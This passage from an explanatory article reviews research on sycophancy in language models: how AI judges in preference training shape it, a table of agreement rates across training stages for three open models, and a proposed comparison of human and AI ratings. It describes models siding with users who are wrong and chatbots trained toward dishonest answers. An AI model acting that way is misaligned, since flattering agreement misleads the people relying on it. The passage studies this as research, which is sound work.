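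This is not quite a test of written principles, since Llama was instructed to act as a customer and had no access to the product list. Training with the same judge produced a far more honest chatbot once the judge was shown the outcome. The difference came from the information the judge had, much as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where the reward model was never given the passage.

The results for Gemma suggest that judges with explicit principles haven't clearly done better. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, grading instructions written by language models slightly raised sycophancy, though the researchers don't claim that AI feedback causes sycophancy in general.

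Changing the judge may also come too late in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy at each stage of three open models, using three tests. On one of them, Perez and colleagues' opinion test, the models sided with the user this often:

| Model | After pretraining | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
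| OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

Across all three tests, preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The largest increase late in training, nearly 12 points for OLMo 3, came after a further stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so raters' preference for agreement is unlikely to explain it.

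By contrast, a study of 17 models by Hong and colleagues, cited by Yao and colleagues, found that alignment training amplifies sycophancy. Yao and colleagues think results conflict partly because many tests count how often a model changes its answer, which also depends on its initial confidence, and later training mostly affects that confidence. One of the three tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences* counts changed answers, but the opinion test doesn't.

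If models learn much of their sycophancy by imitating example answers, a better judge at the preference stage has to remove existing sycophancy as well as avoid rewarding it. Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests this is possible, since strong pressure towards correction nearly eliminated agreement in the muscle example. The judge would have to reliably prefer correction when the user is wrong.

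The cleanest comparison would be to train the same model twice on the same prompts and answers, once with human ratings and once with AI ratings, and measure sycophancy in both versions. None of these studies did this. Varying what the judges can check would also be useful, because a person with the café's accounts may give better feedback than a language model that has read only the conversation.
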